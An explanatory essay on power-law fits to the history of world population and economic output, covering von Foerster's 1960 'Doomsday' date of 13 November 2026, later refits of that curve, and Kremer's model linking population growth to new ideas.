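# Power-law fits to the history of world population and output, and the dates they predict

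## Why does a power law fitted to history end at a date?

For most of recorded history, the world's population has grown faster as it became larger. About 300 million people were alive two thousand years ago. According to *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001), that number took more than 1,600 years to double. The population later doubled from one billion to two in 123 years, from 1804 to 1927, and from three billion to six in 39 years, from 1960 to 1999.

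The world economy shows a similar pattern. Economists measure it by gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for prices. No accounts exist for early dates, so those estimates rest on simple assumptions. David Roodman studied the record for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now named Coefficient Giving. His series in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each in 1990 dollars, which makes GWP $1.6 billion. By 2019 it is about $74 trillion in the same dollars, twice the figure for 2000.

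Since 1960, several researchers have found that a single power law fits the history of world population or output well. The fitted curve rises to infinity at a definite date, which is 2026 in the best-known fit to population and 2047 or about 2052 in two fits to output. AI forecasters became interested in this work because the long record is a check on the usual expectation that growth will stay near its recent pace. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, used that record to judge how likely gross world product (GWP) is to grow by more than 30 percent a year at some point before 2100.

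An infinite population or economy is impossible. The date follows from the form of the equation by a few lines of algebra.

### From a rising growth rate to an end date

A quantity's growth rate is its yearly change as a share of its size. Growth is exponential when that rate stays fixed. The world economy has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, according to Davidson's summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021). At exactly 3 percent, it would double about every 23 years, whatever its size. An exponential curve eventually passes any bound, but it is finite at every date.

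Growth is superexponential when the growth rate itself rises as the quantity gets larger. The power law is one precise version of this. Write y for the size of the population or the economy, and suppose that

growth rate = s · y^B

Here s is a constant that sets the pace of growth, and B, the scale exponent, determines how strongly an economy's size affects its growth rate. With B = 1, an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. Roodman's preferred estimate for GWP, in his technical paper *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), is B = 0.55, at which a doubling of size raises the growth rate by 46 percent. With B = 0, size makes no difference and growth is exponential.

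The yearly change in y is the growth rate times y, so

dy/dt = s · y^(1+B)

The easiest way to solve this is to follow y^(−B) instead of y. That quantity gets smaller as y gets larger, and the chain rule gives the speed at which it shrinks:

d(y^(−B))/dt = −B · y^(−B−1) · dy/dt = −sB

All the y's cancel. So y^(−B) falls by the same amount every year, like the water in a tank with a steady leak, and a positive number that falls at constant speed reaches zero at a definite moment. Call that moment T, the end date. At T the value of y^(−B) is zero, which means that y is infinite. Before T we have y^(−B) = sB(T − t), or, rearranged,

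y = (sB(T − t))^(−1/B)

Putting this back into the formula for the growth rate gives a very convenient rule:

growth rate = 1 / (B × years left)

The constant s has dropped out, so the time left depends only on B and the current growth rate on the curve. If growth is 3 percent a year and B = 1, the time left is 1/0.03, or about 33 years. It is about 61 years if B = 0.55 and about 333 years if B = 0.1. As B approaches zero, the time left grows without limit, and at B = 0 growth is exponential and there is no end date.

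Sixty-one years from 2019 is 2080, but Roodman's date is 2047. The rule is exact for the fitted curve, which the actual economy need not follow. Roodman fits the whole record since 10,000 BCE, and a smooth curve through that record climbs faster than the economy has lately. A curve with B = 0.55 that ends in 2047 has 28 years left in 2019, so at that point it must be growing by 6.5 percent a year.

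Doubling times show the same thing with less algebra. When B = 1, y is proportional to 1/(T − t), so it doubles whenever the time left halves. If T is 2050 and we start in 1850, the first doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50, and the next takes 25, ending in 2025. The series 100 + 50 + 25 + … sums to 200, so infinitely many doublings fit before 2050. The blogger Scott Alexander gives a population version in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019). If the population is 100 million in AD 1, and the doubling time starts at 1,000 years and halves after each doubling, the population reaches 1.6 billion in about 1875 and grows without limit as the date approaches about 2000.

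With B = 0.55 the doublings shorten more slowly, each lasting 68 percent as long as the one before. From the same start in 1850, the first three take 63, 43 and 30 years, and the whole series again adds up to 200 years. Each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before, so whenever B is above 0 that factor is below 1 and the sum is finite. Johansen and Sornette also point out that any positive power of size, however small, produces an end date.

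"Hyperbolic" growth strictly means B = 1, which makes the curve a hyperbola, but some writers use the word for any B above 0, and this has caused some confusion. Ben Garfinkel argued against the hyperbolic reading of economic history in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), where he defined hyperbolic growth as a growth rate roughly proportional to output. Roodman objected in a comment that this tests the wrong thing, because evidence against B = 1 doesn't rule out B = 0.55, and a curve with B = 0.55 still reaches infinity at a finite date. Roodman is right on the mathematics, since the curve ends at some date for any B above 0, and the value of B affects how soon that date comes.

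Acceleration alone does not produce a date, though. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek distinguish two kinds of growth explosion, one in which the growth rate rises without bound over infinite time and one in which output becomes infinite in finite time. Roodman points out that the demographer Ronald Lee's 1988 model of population and technology allows only the first kind. Its solutions can grow ever faster and still be finite at every date.

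The simplest case of this kind has a growth rate proportional to the logarithm of size. If the doubling from 2 units to 4 takes 100 years, the next doublings take 58, 42, 32 and 26 years. They keep getting shorter, but too slowly for their sum to stay finite, so there is no end date. A predicted end date therefore depends on the assumption that growth follows a *power* of size, and the data can support that assumption only for sizes the world has already reached.

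### The straight line on a logarithmic plot

Most readers meet these fits as a picture of a straight line. Taking logarithms of the solution shows where the line comes from:

log y = constant − (1/B) · log(T − t)

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before the end date are evenly spaced. Plotting both size and years left on such scales turns the power law into a straight line with steepness 1/B.

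Roodman plots his series for gross world product (GWP) in three ways. On ordinary axes it looks like a hockey stick. With a logarithmic scale for GWP alone, exponential growth would appear as a straight line, but the data curve well away from one. With a logarithmic scale for time as well, counted back from 2047, the points closely follow a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from it. Extended forward, the line reaches $500 trillion ten years before 2047, $30.7 quadrillion one year before, and $1.9 quintillion a tenth of a year before. Output rises about sixtyfold each time the remaining time falls by a factor of ten. The logarithmic time axis never reaches zero, so output on the line grows without limit as 2047 approaches.

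Nobody can draw the horizontal axis of this picture without first choosing T. In Smith and Moore's *World Population Growth* (2004), a teaching module for the Mathematical Association of America, students try different values of T until the plot is as straight as they can make it. Johansen and Sornette plotted world population with end dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050. The later dates gave a better fit in recent years and a somewhat worse one in early years.

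Moving the date T from 2030 to 2050 changes its distance from AD 1 from 2,029 years to 2,049, about 1 percent, which is too little to see on a logarithmic scale. The same move changes its distance from 1998 from 32 years to 52, more than 60 percent. The choice of T therefore shifts the recent points sideways, where a slowdown would show, while barely moving the ancient ones.

Alexander's post shows how the choice of date can affect whether the data appear to break from a power law. He plotted the time the world economy took to double against years before 2020, a date he picked only so that the logarithms would exist. (On a true power law the doubling time is proportional to the years left, so this plot should also be straight.) His points followed a line until about 1960, then left it. When a commenter redrew the chart with 2050 and 2100 in place of 2020, the last points bunched together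 and a straight line passed nearly through them. Alexander replied with a version that has the logarithm of output on the horizontal axis, and he said it shows the same pattern. This version is better evidence for a break because it doesn't use a date, so the choice of T can't produce or hide the break.

This type of plot also requires the end date, T, to lie after the last observation, because negative numbers have no logarithm.

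For B = 1, a different plot shows both the end date and any departure from the fit, and doesn't require choosing a date beforehand. One divided by size equals s(T − t), which is a straight line against calendar time and reaches zero at the end date. Ron Nielsen recommends this method of reciprocal values in *Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years* (2017). He had already applied it to world GDP in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015). The points follow a line from AD 1000 to about 1955, then leave it some 17 years before the line reaches zero in 1972.

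But the method assumes B = 1. For any other exponent one has to plot y^(−B), which means choosing B in advance. Korotayev and Malkov's *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) shows how much that choice matters. It fits the historian Angus Maddison's estimates for AD 1 to 1973 with B = 1 and again with B = 0.5. The last column below comes from applying the rule for the growth rate to those results.

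| Series | B | End date | Share of variation explained | Growth rate of the curve in 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World GDP | 1 | 1987 | 99.56% | 7.1% |
| World GDP | 0.5 | 2006 | 99.86% | 6.1% |
| World population | 1 | 2014 | 99.91% | 2.4% |
| World population | 0.5 | 2065 | 99.63% | 2.2% |

All four curves fit extremely well by the usual measure. The fit is slightly better with B = 0.5 for output and with B = 1 for population, but the choice of exponent moves the date by 19 years for output and by 51 for population. The growth rates within each pair are close, because any curve that follows the data has to rise about as steeply as the data do at the end. This fixes the product of B and the years left but constrains each one separately much less, so the date depends heavily on the exponent. Halving B slightly more than doubles the years left.

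### Fitting levels or fitting growth rates

The fits in the table are fits to levels. They take the size of the population or the economy at each date and look for the solution curve that passes closest. T and B are among the numbers estimated. Johansen and Sornette found that estimating everything at once works badly, because many different combinations gave errors within a few percent of each other, so they fixed T and looked at the logarithmic plot. When they did leave T free, for population up to 1998, the fit gave an end date of 2078 and an exponent equivalent to B = 0.53, far from 2026 and a B of about 1.

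The alternative is to compute the growth rate between each observation and the next, and estimate how it depends on size. On logarithmic scales the power law is again a straight line, with slope B, and neither axis involves an end date. The researcher then calculates the end date T from B, s and the latest size. The economist Michael Kremer used this method in 1993 on a population series running to 1960. Roodman reports that Kremer obtained B = 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11.

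One advantage of fitting growth rates is that the result can imply no end date, whereas fitting the solution curve to levels assumes one from the start. Garfinkel ran a growth-rate regression on population before 1700 and found an exponent between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, which corresponds to exponential growth. He did not rely on the result because he thinks the early data are too poor.

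Fitting growth rates also handles shocks better than fitting levels. A plague that kills a third of the population lowers its size for generations, because later growth starts from a smaller base. A standard fit to levels treats each of those low values as an independent error, whereas a fit to growth rates measures growth over each interval from the population's actual size at the start.

Growth rates calculated from ancient population estimates are noisy. Suppose two estimates show a rise of 20 percent, and each could be wrong by 15 percent. The true change could then be anything from a fall of 11 percent to a rise of 62 percent. The intervals between observations also range from thousands of years for the earliest to ten or fewer for the latest. Roodman objects that Kremer's method does not work out how the shocks of one decade affect growth over a century. His own model starts each interval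 from the last observed size and lets random shocks compound. It gives a range of possible end dates, with a median of 2047.

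## How did a fit to population arrive at 13 November 2026, and how has it fared?

The year 2026 comes from *Doomsday* (1960), a five-page article in *Science* by Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois, and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. The article's full title includes the exact day, Friday, 13 November 2026. According to its subtitle, the population will approach infinity on that day "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia".

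### Coalitions against nature

The argument begins with an imaginary population that has unlimited food, no dangers and no harmful competition. Its members have children and die at fixed average rates. The growth rate is the birth rate minus the death rate, and it doesn't depend on the population's size, so the population grows exponentially.

Biologists usually account for the limits of real environments by making the growth rate fall as the population rises. If it falls in a straight line, the population follows an S-shaped "logistic" curve and settles at a fixed size. Fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes grow roughly like this, because each newcomer competes with the others for food.

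Von Foerster and colleagues thought that people might differ from other creatures because they communicate. In their game-theoretic account, creatures that can't communicate well play against one another, and what one gains the others mostly lose. People can form coalitions, and if these grow to include everyone, the whole population is in effect a single player whose only opponent is nature. A bigger coalition may cope better with hazards, so the growth rate could rise with numbers. Von Foerster's group cited the growth of cities and of mass communication as signs that human coalitions had been widening.

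They wrote this as

growth rate = a₀ · N^(1/k)

where N is the population. It is the power law of the previous section with B = 1/k, and its solution is

N = K / (T − t)^k

The authors called T "doomsday".

The coalition argument gives a reason for growth to speed up as numbers rise, but it doesn't determine how steeply. The authors introduced the power form "tentatively" and estimated k from the data. A good fit can't confirm the argument, because any other process that makes the growth rate proportional to population leads to the same curve. The authors seem to have recognized this, since they noted that the formula described the record adequately even without the theory.

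### The fit and the choice of day

They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and discarded any that looked like copies of one another. World totals suited them better than regional ones because migration and local disasters matter less. A note adds that they left the 1958 figure out of the calculation. The method of least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors, then gave three values:

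- T = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The data typically deviated from the curve by about 7 percent. A k of 0.99 means B is 1.01, so the curve is almost exactly a hyperbola. If we round k to 1, the population multiplied by the years left until 13 November 2026 is always 179 billion.

The 13th of November is day 317 of the year, and 317/365 is 0.87. It is also von Foerster's birthday. Yakovenko (2025) treats the choice of day as a joke in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. Roodman has doubts about how the authors estimated the date, and the coincidence does look suspicious. Two decimals of a year cover less than four days, so an ordinary fit would land on the birthday about one time in a hundred. The Polish radio station RMF24 claims in *Koniec świata w piątek 13 listopada 2026 roku?* that von Foerster designed the model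 to confirm a scenario he had fixed in advance, but it gives no evidence.

However the day was chosen, it makes little difference to the fit. T has a standard error of five and a half years, so the curve would have followed the data almost as well if T were several months earlier or later. The data do support a date in the first half of this century if one assumes B = 1. Korotayev and Malkov's fit with that exponent, for example, gave a date of 2014.

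Two of the printed numbers don't follow from the paper's own equations. According to its equation 8, the time the population needs to grow by a factor p is

(1 − p^(−1/k)) × years left

With k = 0.99, the factor in the doubling-time formula should be 0.503, but the paper prints 0.445. Using 0.503, the formula predicts that the population would take 112 years to double from 1804 and 34 years from 1960. The actual doublings took 123 and 39 years. The printed factor gives 99 and 30, which is further off. Setting k to exactly 1 in the conversion from K gives the printed a₀ of 5.5 × 10^−12, but with k = 0.99 it should be about 4.3 × 10^−12. Neither error affects the predicted date, because the paper fits T, K and k directly.

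### Could Charlemagne have predicted it?

The authors also claimed that Charlemagne, using the formula and the population evidence available to him, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put the margin by 1960 at about 10 years. They described the calculations as simple and did not show them.

Since there was no doomsday to compare with, "predicted" can only mean that a fit to the earlier data would have given a date near 2026. This is a sensible test, because if a single power law describes the whole record, fitting only the earlier part should give roughly the same date.

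Newer estimates of past population don't support the claim that the date could have been predicted centuries earlier. Yakovenko fitted a closely related curve to data from 10,000 BCE to 1700, and it reaches infinity in the year 3130. On those figures, an adviser to Elizabeth I would have missed 2026 by about 1,100 years. The 1960 formula also gives only about 95 million people for AD 1, about a third of the 300 million that Johansen and Sornette use. The claim therefore depends heavily on the 24 estimates used in 1960.

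They also ran the formula backwards for fun. It gives 200,000 people a million years ago, which isn't absurd, and a single person some 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

### What the authors wanted

At the time, optimists about population growth expected technology to keep pace with it, and pessimists expected hunger. Von Foerster and his students agreed with the optimists about food. The population had stayed close to the curve through several technological revolutions, so they concluded that people had always found ways to feed themselves, and they expected this to continue for at least three more generations. But they objected that the great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" instead of starving.

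They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism for population that works like a thermostat. To hold the population constant, births have to equal deaths, and since nobody wanted shorter lives, the birth rate had to fall. In 1960 this meant cutting it to about half, or slightly more than two children per family. They mentioned two suggestions, taxes on larger families and space travel, and joked that the space travellers could not have permits to return. The astronomer von Hoerner (1975) later argued in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion* that even perfect technology for settling other worlds could not solve the problem.

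The prediction of an infinite population was therefore a way to get attention for birth control. Time (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe people would fill the universe in 66 years. Korotayev and Malkov also read the date as tongue-in-cheek. In the same spirit, they used their own fit to world GDP to calculate an "economic doomsday" on Saturday, 23 July 2005.

### Letters to *Science*

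Many readers took the paper seriously all the same. Keay wrote in *Future Of The Human Race*, a 1961 article for a New Zealand newspaper, that few population studies had made such a startling impact. In March, *Doomsday* by Robertson, Bond and colleagues (1961) began an eleven-page exchange in *Science* that contained four letters and a reply from von Foerster and his co-authors. The demographer Ansley Coale continued the argument in June. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*, a list of the papers in the dispute, also includes a 1962 reply in which von Foerster and his co-authors distinguish "projections" from "forecasts".

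According to Antena 3's *Apocalipsa* (2026), a Romanian news report, some critics called the work ridiculous and plainly absurd, and the authors firmly defended their mathematics. One objection was that a human pregnancy takes nine months, which limits how fast any population can grow. Even if every girl and woman, of any age, had one child every year and nobody died, the population would grow at only 50 percent a year. The growth rate on the 1960 curve is 0.99 divided by the years left until 13 November 2026, so it passes 50 percent in late 2024. The formula had to fail by then at the latest, and under any realistic assumption about births it had to fail decades earlier.

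This objection is correct, but the authors could accept it because they had never claimed that the population would become infinite. It was more useful to ask how long the formula would work.

Demographers' own record with long-range formulas was poor. *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* (2021) describes how the biologist Raymond Pearl and others fitted logistic curves to human numbers and announced a series of maximum populations, each of which the world then exceeded. Umpleby argued in 1990 that the dispute looked like a scientific revolution, with demographers assuming stability and natural scientists observing instability.

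RMF24 reports that the equation also appeared outside demography, in genetics and ecology textbooks, in a speech in Canada's parliament supporting pesticides, and in legal arguments over abortion in the United States.

### The formula against the count

James Serrin revisited the prediction in *Science* in 1975 with *Is Doomsday on Target?*, and Umpleby did so in 1987 with *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The population was indeed ahead of schedule in 1987, at about 5 billion people compared with the formula's 4.7 billion.

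The table below compares the formula with mid-year population counts. The 1975 count is the United Nations estimate, and the 1990 count is the UN figure given in Cohen's *How Many People Can Earth Hold?* (1992). The next two come from Moffett's *Population Question Revisited* (1994) and Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997). The last is the World Bank figure that Yakovenko uses.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Count (billions) | Count compared with formula |
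|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.0 | 7% above |
| 1975 | 3.62 | 4.07 | 12% above |
| 1990 | 5.10 | 5.3 | 4% above |
| 1994 | 5.73 | 5.6 | 2% below |
| 1997 | 6.30 | 5.8 | 8% below |
| 1999 | 6.76 | 6.0 | 11% below |
| 2023 | 53.8 | 8.06 | 85% below |

World population fell below the formula's prediction in about 1993. In November 1992 Cohen gave the population as 5.5 billion, while the formula gives 5.45 billion. By the summer of 1994 the population was below the prediction, but Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says that it was still ahead of schedule at the halfway point in 1994. The gap was then only a percent or two, so using a slightly different population series is enough to move the crossing by a year.

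IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the 1960 formula came closer to the actual population in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections did.

But the population counts are misleading about when the pattern broke. The population grew by about 2.0 percent a year from 1960 to 1975 and by about 1.8 percent a year from 1975 to 1990, so growth had already stopped accelerating. The curve's growth rate was only 1.5 percent in 1960 and did not reach 2 percent until about 1977. The actual population therefore pulled ahead of the curve until about 1977, and the curve took another 16 years to catch up. UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) cites the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen as saying that the growth rate peaked in the early 1960s. So the law failed within a few years of publication, but this was not visible in the totals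 for about three decades.

The World Bank put the world's population at 8.06 billion in the middle of 2023, and it has been growing by roughly 70 million people a year, so it was about 8.3 billion on 13 November 2026. The formula gives 179 billion for 13 November 2025. The increase from 3.0 billion in 1960 to 8.3 billion averages 1.5 percent a year, which is also the curve's growth rate for 1960, so the population ended up about where exponential growth at that rate would have taken it.

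The birth rate has also fallen as much as the authors had asked. IBTimes UK puts it at slightly less than half the rate of 1960. The drop was part of the demographic transition, the fall in deaths and then in births that has accompanied rising incomes. Halving births would have stopped growth at the death rates of 1960, but death rates have fallen too, so the population kept growing.

### A new end date, and a peak in place of infinity

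Physicists have continued to fit this curve. *Hominid evolution* (2010) gives a version in which population multiplied by the years left is 240 billion and the end date is about 2040. It agrees well with the data before 2000, and the later end date delays its failure, but it gives about 14.5 billion people by the middle of 2023. Changing the model can move the date much further. Roodman's random-growth model, fitted to population, has a median end date of 2175.

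Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, refitted the population record in 2025 with data up to 2023. He plotted one divided by the population against time, as Nielsen did for world GDP. His points lie near a straight line from about 1800 to 2000, and the line reaches zero in 2030, a few years after the 2026 date published in 1960.

His full curve is slightly more general than a pure power law. The growth rate is the sum of two terms:

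growth rate = 1/A + N/C

Growth is nearly exponential while the population is small and the first term dominates, then becomes hyperbolic as the population grows and the second term takes over. Yakovenko needs two sets of constants, one for the time before about 1693, which gives an end date of 3130, and another for the time after, which gives 2030. At the changeover, the yearly increase in population roughly quadruples. He attributes this to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and finds that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000. He therefore rejects a single hyperbola for all of history but keeps the hyperbola for the last three centuries.

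After 2000 his points rise above the straight line, which means that population has grown more slowly than the hyperbola. To follow them he borrows a formula from quantum physics. In the hyperbola, 1/N is equal to (T − t)/C. He replaces it with

1/N = √((T − t)² + w²) / C

where w is 32 years. A century or more before T, the w² hardly matters and the curve is close to the old one. At T itself the first term under the root vanishes and 1/N equals w/C, which is small but not zero. So the population reaches a maximum of C/w. With C at 263 billion, that is about 8.2 billion people in 2030, where the hyperbola would have become infinite.

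Treating 2030 as confirmation of the 1960 date is a problem because the agreement with 2026 comes partly from the shape Yakovenko chose for the ending of his curve. Without the added w, the curve gives 6.4 billion people in 1990 and 8.4 billion in 1999, when the counts were 5.3 and 6.0 billion. Yakovenko explains that the modified curve always lies below the plain hyperbola, so it can match the data only if the hyperbola lies above them, and this brings the end date forward to 2030. He also grants that end dates of 2040 and 2050 allow decent fits to the data up to 2000, but the square-root formula then can't match the years since, which rules them out.

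In 1996 the Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza modified the hyperbola so that the yearly increase, rather than the population itself, would peak at the end date. On his curve the population levels off and never falls. Yakovenko rejects this curve because the yearly increase had peaked by about 2000, too early for an end date of 2030.

Yakovenko's curve is symmetrical around its peak, so the population should fall as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion by 2062. The data up to 2023 don't require this symmetry. He argues for it on the grounds that the time scale of growth can't become shorter than a human life, and twice w is 64 years. The United Nations expects the population to peak in the mid-2080s.

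The first part of this forecast has already gone wrong. The exact version of the fit peaks at 8.23 billion, which the population probably passed around the end of 2025. The curve rises by about 40 million people a year from the middle of 2023 to November 2026, but the world has been adding nearly twice as many. Yakovenko allows that the decline might come a decade or two late, which he considers negligible on the scale of human history, but a delay that long would be a large error in a forecast of the population in 2050.

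### Looking at growth rates instead

A second analysis from 2025, *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska), plots the reciprocal of the growth rate at each date instead of fitting totals. If population follows a power law, this reciprocal equals B times the years left until the predicted date, so it falls in a straight line to zero. A change in growth shows immediately on this plot, unlike on a plot of totals.

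They find that the reciprocal of the growth rate fell along an approximately straight line from about 1680 to 1966, with some disturbances before 1790. Extended forward, the line reaches zero in 2026. Since 1966 the reciprocal has been rising, and the population has followed a different power law, in proportion to (t − 1919)^1.1. The growth rate on this curve is 1.1 divided by the number of years since 1919, which gives 2.3 percent in 1966 and 1.0 percent in 2024. The break comes 27 years before the population totals fall behind the 1960 formula, as one would expect from the table.

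The older half of this result deserves some caution. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues built their series of 206 values by combining published estimates, rejecting gross errors and smoothing the rest until they could calculate growth rates from it, and smoothing makes any line look straighter. The turn in the 1960s is much more secure because population counts from that period are good.

Their plot also disagrees with the 1960 paper about earlier history. It shows roughly exponential growth from 1100 to 1680, and a growth rate that rose and fell several times before that. *Global population*, an earlier paper from the same group, also found that growth did not speed up steadily, with breaks at times such as the fall of the Roman Empire.

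Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues, citing Serrin and Umpleby, report that later estimates of the exponent k range from just above 0.7 to 1. The corresponding values of B run from about 1.4 down to 1, so at 2 percent growth the predicted date is between 35 and 50 years away. Johansen and Sornette's fits with end dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 have k values of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. Yakovenko considers all three so close to 1, given the scatter in the data, that they give no reason to prefer a more general power law.

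The two analyses from 2025 start from much the same population history, and both put the end date of the old curve within four years of 2026, but they disagree about what comes next. If the pattern that Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues find since 1966 continued, there would be about 11 billion people in 2062, almost twice as many as on Yakovenko's curve.

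## What could make growth speed up as population and output rise?

The coalition argument of 1960 did not determine how steeply growth should speed up. Economists later worked out a more specific mechanism, a feedback loop between people and ideas. More people have more ideas, and better ideas raise output. Where most people live near subsistence, more output keeps more people alive, and they have more ideas in turn.

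The loop relies on the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once, which economists call nonrivalry. Every farmer can use the design of a plough, for example, even though only one at a time can use a particular plough. Inventing the plough takes the same effort whether a thousand farmers will use it or a billion. So if each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large makes twice as many inventions, and everybody can use all of them.

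### Kremer's model

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned the loop into equations. Output Y depends on technology A and population P, with a fixed amount of land:

Y = A · P^α

The exponent α is below 1 because more people have to share the same land. Kremer suggests one third as a generous estimate of land's share of production, which makes α two thirds. Doubling the population then raises output by only 59 percent, so income per person falls by 21 percent.

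Next comes the assumption of the economist Thomas Malthus that population grows when income is above some subsistence level and shrinks when it is below. Call that level m. In the simplest version population adjusts at once, so income per person, A · P^(α−1), always equals m. Solving for P gives

P = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

If α is two thirds, the exponent is 3, so doubling technology supports eight times as many people at the same income. Since m is fixed, the growth rate of P is the growth rate of A divided by 1 − α.

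The last part is a rule for new ideas. If each person is equally inventive and each idea improves technology by a fixed percentage, then

growth rate of A = g · P

where g measures how inventive people are. Putting the pieces together,

growth rate of P = (g/(1−α)) · P

This is the power law with B = 1 and s = g/(1−α). Output is m times the population, so it follows the same law. Kremer mentions in a footnote that the population would become infinite in finite time if nothing interrupted the loop.

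The value B = 1 comes from the rule for ideas, and Kremer also considers a more flexible rule:

yearly increase in A = g · P^ψ · A^φ

The exponent ψ is above 1 if people are more inventive in large groups, for example because cities bring them together, and below 1 if they often duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects the search for more. At φ = 1 each idea adds a fixed percentage to technology, and at φ = 0 it adds a fixed amount, which is a smaller and smaller percentage as technology improves. The same substitution as before now gives

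B = ψ − (1 − φ)(1 − α)

If ψ = 1, φ = 0 and α = 2/3, then B = 2/3. Growth still accelerates and the curve still has an end date, even though each new idea matters less than the one before.

### What the population record supports

Kremer tested the model on a population series that starts a million years ago. He compared the growth rate in each of 37 intervals with the population at the start of that interval. In a straight-line fit, yearly growth rises by 0.52 percentage points for each additional billion people, and the intercept is close to zero, as B = 1 requires.

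Kremer then estimated the exponent, B, from the data. He gave long intervals more weight because growth rates averaged over them are less noisy. The estimate for the whole series is 1.03, with a standard error of 0.08. When the series ends with the 1960–1970 interval, the estimate is 1.22. Kremer did not calculate end dates from these estimates, but his constants and the 1960 population give about 2023 for B = 1.03 and 2002 for B = 1.22.

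Without the weights, Kremer's table gives B = 1.43 for the whole series and B = 0.91 for the shorter one. These two values seem to have been swapped in print. The curve with B = 1.43 implies population growth of 3.8 percent a year in 1980, about twice the actual rate, so it can hardly be the best fit to data that include 1980.

All these estimates are far above zero, but Kremer advises treating them with caution because quite different exponents fit almost as well. Roodman gets about half of Kremer's 1.03 when he fits his random-growth model to population since 10,000 BCE.

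The regressions also can't show that population growth was the cause. Perhaps advances in technology sped up further advances, and population grew as a result. Kremer's flexible rule can represent this possibility. If ψ = 0, so that population size doesn't affect technological progress, B can still be 1 provided that φ is about 4. With that φ, a doubling of technology makes its growth rate eight times as high. Kremer reckons that technology had doubled since the Second World War, but its growth rate rose by nothing like a factor of eight. He concludes that φ is at most 1, which means that population size must matter. This reasoning assumes that φ was the same in the Stone Age as in the twentieth century. Kremer admits that the record over time can't rule out a φ of 4 that fell recently, though he finds this implausible.

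### Societies without contact

Kremer looked for better evidence on cause in places that could not share ideas. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the sea level and flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. If people had been spread about evenly until then, regions with more land began their isolation with more people, and under the model they should have advanced faster.

By 1500 the regions ranked in technology by land area, as predicted. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. The people of mainland Australia were hunters and gatherers. Those of Tasmania lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and a way to make fire. On Flinders Island, a much smaller island nearby, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If land area made no difference, the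 chance of this order among the four inhabited regions would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

Kremer also used the model to calculate each region's expected population density. He set the model's constant to match the actual density of the Old World.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
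| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The model is about right for Australia and Tasmania, where it predicts almost no growth, but it predicts less than a sixth of the actual population density of the Americas. A bigger problem is that the constant has to be more than six times the value from the population regressions. At that value, the Old World's population would have been growing by 1.4 percent a year in 1500, compared with 0.25 percent in Kremer's world series, and would have become infinite in about 1573.

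Kremer notes that the constant is too high and suggests several reasons, including an underestimate of the population in 10,000 BCE and differences in land quality. Starting with 10 million people instead of about 4 million, and counting sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region, raises the prediction for the Americas to about 0.2. The comparison is therefore decent evidence that isolated groups with more people invented more, though it covers only a handful of cases. It does little to support the exact form of the equation, which determines the end date.

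### The same loop without an end date

Ronald Lee's 1988 model, which Kremer built on, has the same loop. Population rises with income, and technology improves faster when there are more people. Lee's reason for the second link differed partly from Kremer's, because he followed the economist Ester Boserup's idea that crowding forces people to adopt better methods. Kremer objects that on this view people should have tried less hard to invent as their incomes rose, but incomes and technology rose together.

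In Lee's equations, as Roodman sets them out, growth rates depend on the logarithms of population and technology, so the model has no end date. In the simplest case, with a single quantity, each doubling of the quantity adds a fixed amount to its growth rate, whereas in Kremer's model each doubling also doubles the growth rate. The logarithm of the quantity in Lee's model therefore grows exponentially, and the quantity itself grows as the exponential of an exponential.

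Kremer's data do not favour this simple version. As the population grew from 4 million to 100 million, which is 4.6 doublings, its annual growth rate rose by 0.13 percentage points. Over the next 4.9 doublings, to 3 billion, the rate rose by 1.9 points. If the growth rate depended on the logarithm of population, the two increases should have been about equal, so a power law is closer to the data. But Lee's full model has two variables and can fit the data more flexibly, so this comparison doesn't settle whether the loop leads to an end date.

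### When more output no longer means more people

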